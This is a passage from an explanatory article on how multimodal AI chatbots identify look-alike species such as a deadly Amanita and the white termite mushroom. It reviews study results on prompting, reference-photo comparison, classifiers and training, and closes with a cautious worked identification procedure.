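| Describe the leaf, then compare | 41.3% | 42.3% |
| Also list evidence for and against every variety | 37.3% | 48.0% |

Describing the leaf first helped Gemini and hurt Kimi, and listing evidence for and against did the reverse. Some of these differences may be chance, because accuracy varied widely between the ten rounds of the test, with standard deviations of 7 to 20 points. Gemini's stated confidence stayed between 85% and 89% across all six versions of the prompt that Wang and Zhang tried, while accuracy never exceeded 41.3%. A checklist can therefore make an answer look more careful without making the chatbot's stated confidence more accurate.

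Asking a model to reason before naming an object can lower its accuracy. In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) asked five open models for either a name alone or some reasoning followed by a name. With reasoning, every model's average accuracy across aircraft, flowers, cars and pets fell by 2 to 6 points. Qwen2.5-VL dropped from 51.1% to 36.3% on flowers, though every model improved on pets. The study didn't test the full procedure, because the models reasoned generally rather than checking a list of features, and they have only 2 to 8 billion parameters. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more text helps.

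The content of the comparison matters too. When Ding and colleagues added a sentence on how each candidate bird differs from its look-alikes, Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 62.9% to 65.1%, but it fell to 59.5% when the sentence described a different species. Qwen2.5-VL gained nothing from the correct sentence, at 63.1% compared with 63.0%.

Shortening the list of candidates is another way to focus the comparison. In *From Glance to Focus*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that removing other names often corrected a mistake, even when the wrong name stayed on the list. (This is a different Yang team from the one that studied stated confidence.) Chance explains part of this result, because when only the right name and the wrong one are left, a blind guess would correct half of the mistakes. The researchers also knew which name was right and kept it on the list. A chatbot that shortens its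 own list can drop the correct species, and checking the remaining names can't then correct the mistake.

During a feature check, a model may make up observations if it has already settled on a name, filling in the features that usually go with it. It may also do so when a feature is hidden and the prompt allows only "present" or "absent". Each checklist item therefore needs a "not visible" option, but even then a model can report a ring on a mushroom stalk that has none.

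The value of a check depends heavily on how well the model reads the feature. Suppose a ring is visible in 90% of Amanita photos and 5% of termite-mushroom photos. A perfect reader's report of a ring would multiply the odds of an Amanita by 0.90/0.05 = 18. If the model reads the ring correctly with probability r, the factor becomes

[0.90r + 0.10(1 − r)] / [0.05r + 0.95(1 − r)].

| Share of stalks read correctly | Factor for the odds of an Amanita |
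|---|---|
| 100% | 18 |
| 95% | 9.1 |
| 80% | 3.2 |
| 60% | 1.4 |

A model's reading of a feature is of little use if it is right 60% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash read a bird's bill length much more accurately than its tail shape, so a checklist that treats both readings as equally reliable will give far too much weight to tail shape.

### Comparing the photo with references

Ding and colleagues built a digital field guide with one reference photo per species. An encoder first picks out the species whose photos are most similar to the user's. The multimodal model then receives the user's photo with one of these references at a time and is prompted to answer whether both show the same species. The system chooses the species with the highest probability of "yes".

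One of their tests used 682 photos of 341 kinds of fungi. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Fungi named correctly |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with a list of all the names | 8.2% |
| Encoder alone, most similar reference photo | 30.2% |
| Model with text on four candidates | 29.0% |
| Model with photos of four candidates, all together | 32.8% |
| Model with photos of four candidates, one at a time | 34.2% |
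| Model with photos of about 11 candidates, one at a time | 38.1% |
| The same, plus the location | 46.2% |

The encoder's shortlist accounted for most of the improvement over the model alone. Comparing photos added another 8 points, and using location added 8 more.

Reference photos helped more than descriptions. With the same four candidates and the same one-at-a-time questions, the model identified 22.6% of the fungi correctly when given only the species' names, 26.4% when Wikipedia text was added and 34.2% when a photo replaced the text. Ding and colleagues point out that Wikipedia's bird descriptions start with size and general shape, which look-alikes share. Field-guide text is more promising if it states how look-alikes differ, as their sentences about similar species did.

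Showing all the reference photos together biased the model towards the first one. On a set of similar birds, Qwen2.5-VL was right 86.5% of the time when the correct photo came first and 57.4% when it came fourth. Comparing the image with each reference separately avoids this bias.

More references can also make a model less accurate. *DeepTaxon* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL on photos of 10,000 species. Its accuracy fell from 32.8% with four candidate species and one photo of each to 21.6% with 32 candidates and four photos of each, even though the longer list was more likely to include the correct species. After the model was trained on such comparisons, its accuracy rose with more references, from 44.5% to 61.6%.

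Retrieval can't help when the right species isn't among the candidates. In the fungi test, the larger group of candidates included it for only 71.6% of the photos. A poor reference photo can also cause errors. One bird's only reference photo was a backlit silhouette, and the model chose a look-alike with a better picture.

A careful system should then report that nothing matches. Wang and colleagues trained theirs to do so, but it did this reliably only when the mismatch was obvious. Given a photo of a car and a collection of species, the model reported no match 99.8% of the time, compared with 49.4% for flowers missing from the collection and 15.6% for missing butterflies. Otherwise, it usually named another species. If a reference collection includes the white termite mushroom but not *Amanita exitialis*, the system could easily identify a photo of the Amanita as the termite mushroom, with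 a reference picture that makes the mistake look convincing.

### Consulting a specialised classifier

A chatbot can also pass the photo to a classifier built for one kind of object, but it first has to recognise the broad category so that it doesn't send a mushroom to a plant classifier. The classifier returns a list of names and probabilities, which the chatbot then has to present to the user.

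Such a classifier can be far more accurate within its own field than a multimodal model. On ten varieties of cotton, Wang and Zhang report 39.3% accuracy for GPT-5.4, the best of four multimodal models, and 73.3% for the best trained classifier. On soybeans, the figures were 51.7% and 63.3%. The classifiers had learned from labelled photos of these varieties, while GPT-5.4 had only three reference photos of each.

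Outside that field, the advantage may disappear without any sign in the answer. In the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think*, Thomas O'Shea-Wheller and Katie Murray warn that models which work reliably in the settings they were trained on often fail in new places. Murray adds that a wildlife model can do badly on things it hasn't seen and still seem very confident. Their argument draws on examples from species identification and medical imaging, and it fits the behaviour of classifiers that must always choose from a fixed list. O'Shea-Wheller recommends testing a model in the exact situation where people will use it, since high scores on standard benchmarks don't show how it will do elsewhere.

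Passing the encoder's suggestions to a chatbot can also reduce accuracy. In the test by Wang and colleagues, accepting the encoder's closest match was right 34.6% of the time. When the untrained Qwen2.5-VL chose from the encoder's 16 best candidates, with four photos of each, it was right only 24.9% of the time. It replaced correct suggestions with wrong ones more often than it replaced wrong ones with correct ones. Training raised its accuracy to 60.1%, so a model can learn to improve on the encoder's suggestions, but giving it the encoder isn't enough by itself.

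A chatbot without such training would do better to give the user the classifier's most likely names with their probabilities, and to state which species and regions the classifier covers. If it gives only one name, the user loses the most useful part of the result.

### Training models to compare look-alikes

Prompts and tools leave the model unchanged. Some developers instead train it to connect distinguishing features with names. *ToolFG* (Xue, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier examples. Finedefics (2025) uses contrastive training with descriptions of features to bring a photo's visual features closer to the right narrow name. DiVE-k turns the model's most likely names for a photo into a multiple-choice question and rewards the model for picking the right one, so the training focuses on names it tends to confuse.

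Fine-R1, by He, Geng and Peng (2026), in *Fine-R1*, comes closest to the feature check described above. The model first learns from 404 worked examples with four stages: analyse the image, list candidates, compare them and give a name. A larger model wrote the examples, and people checked them. Reinforcement learning follows, with three photos at a time. Two show the same category and the third shows its closest look-alike. The training increases the ratio

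g = π(o | q, x) / π(o | q, x′),

where π is the probability of writing the answer o to the question q, x is a photo of the right category and x′ is a photo of the look-alike.

Suppose a model answers "termite mushroom" with a probability of 0.60 when shown a termite mushroom and 0.50 when shown an Amanita. The ratio is 1.2, so the answer hardly depends on which mushroom is in the photo. If training lowers the second probability to 0.06, the ratio rises to 10. The model must then be using something that differs between the two photos, but that could still be the background rather than the ring.

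With four training photos per category, Fine-R1 scored 8.5 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL when choosing from a list and 23.8 points higher on open questions. It also improved on categories left out of the training, where the version with 3 billion parameters scored 15.6 points higher than a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. He and colleagues found that neither the visual features nor the model's knowledge of the categories had changed much, and concluded that the model had become better at using what it already knew. That makes the gain on the left-out categories more plausible, but a model still can't use knowledge of a mushroom it has never learned about.

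The results seem to conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues, who found that models learned better from names alone than from names with reasoning written by GPT-4o. They also found that accuracy fell as they made a model reason at greater length during training. But the longest reasoning they describe was 60 to 80 characters, about a dozen words, which is too short to compare two mushrooms feature by feature. Fine-R1 beat a version of reinforcement learning without reasoning by 10.1 points on new categories. Its training with look-alike photos may account for some of that lead, so it isn't clear how much the written comparison contributes.

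Xue and colleagues address a different weakness, vague observations. "Its tail is not long" doesn't distinguish two similar blackbirds, but a tail about half as long as the body points to a boat-tailed grackle. They train a smaller model to call programs that measure proportions or return the colours of a named body part. A stronger model first explores many sequences of measurements. The smaller model then learns from pairs of sequences that begin alike but lead to different names, one right and one wrong. A measurement is harder to invent than a description, but it can still be wrong if the program measures the wrong part or the bird is facing the camera.

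Rewarding a chatbot only for correct names during training encourages it to guess. Wang and colleagues counter this by also rewarding a correct "no match". For look-alikes, the training examples should also include photos where the feature that tells them apart is hidden. The correct answer is then to name both candidates and ask for a photo that shows it.

### Asking the user and wording the answer

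Another photo can provide evidence that processing can't recover from the first one. The chatbot should ask for a view that would help distinguish the remaining candidates, such as the base for the two white mushrooms. If two candidates differ in size, the user can place a coin or ruler beside the object, at the same distance from the camera. A proportion such as tail to body length can be judged from a side view without a ruler.

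Location is easy to provide and often helps, except with look-alikes from the same region. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, it added 7 to 19 points across birds, fungi, butterflies and moths, and plants.

If a chatbot needs another photo, it should ask before naming the object. Once it gives a name, many users have what they wanted and may not send the photo. It should ask only when the photo could change the identification, because people may learn to ignore a request that comes nearly every time, as GPT-6 Astra's did in Quesma's mushroom test.

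Expressing doubt about the identification itself is more useful than adding a general warning. "This is a white termite mushroom. Always consult an expert before eating wild mushrooms" states the identification as certain and adds a warning that would fit any mushroom. "This could be a deadly Amanita or an edible termite mushroom, and the photo doesn't show the part that separates them" makes the identification uncertain and explains what is missing. A percentage would add little unless someone had checked its calibration on similar photos.

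People may plausibly notice the second version more, but accuracy tests can't show whether they do. An experiment would have to show the same photo to two randomly chosen groups, give each group one of the replies, and ask what the mushroom is and whether they would eat it. With 200 people in each group, and 30% willing to eat it after one reply and 20% after the other, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points, just small enough to distinguish the 10-point difference from chance. The experiment should also test whether participants remember the reply a day later, since the doubt it expresses won't protect them if they forget it before deciding whether to eat the mushroom.

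### The full procedure for the white mushroom

A user sends a photo of a white mushroom with its base in the soil and asks what it is. The chatbot crops the original photo to the whole mushroom, from cap to ground, and enlarges it. If the user has suggested a name, the chatbot leaves the name out of this stage.

It then lists *Amanita exitialis*, the white termite mushroom and any other white species that fit, and examines the features that could separate them.

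| Feature | What the photo shows | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| White cap, pale gills | Present | Fits both candidates |
| Ring on the stalk | Not visible, hidden by grass | Nothing, and weak evidence even if visible |
| Cup at the foot | Not visible, underground | Nothing until somebody digs it up |
| Long root | Not visible, underground | Nothing until somebody digs it up |

Next the chatbot compares the photo with references for each candidate, including pictures taken from the same angle. It may also use a classifier that covers both species. If the comparison and the classifier both favour the termite mushroom, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the encoder, the classifier and the chatbot all rely on the same white cap and can all be misled by it.

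The chatbot therefore names both candidates and asks for the location and a photo of the complete base. It should also tell the user to dig the base out carefully and to keep the mushroom away from food in the meantime.

If the new photo shows a cup, the chatbot can report that the mushroom is probably an Amanita and that the group includes deadly species. If it shows a long root and no cup, the termite mushroom becomes much more likely. Suppose the first photo gave the termite mushroom 55%, the Amanita 40% and all other species 5%. Suppose also that a photo like the second one would come from 90% of termite mushrooms, 1% of Amanitas (because the cup broke off or the model misread the picture) and 10% of the others. The probability of a termite mushroom is then

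0.55 × 0.90 / (0.55 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.10) = 0.982.

That is a good identification by the standards of any test in this field, but it is still below the 99.9% threshold calculated earlier for cases where a mistake could be fatal. Reducing the Amanita's probability further wouldn't be enough, because about 1% would remain for species the chatbot never compared, and some of those may be poisonous too. The 98.2% is also only correct if the starting probabilities were right.

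The reply can name the termite mushroom as the best match, list the root and the missing cup as the reasons, and point out what the photos can't show, such as smell and spores. It should not call the mushroom edible. Someone who wants to eat it has to take the whole specimen to a person who can examine it.
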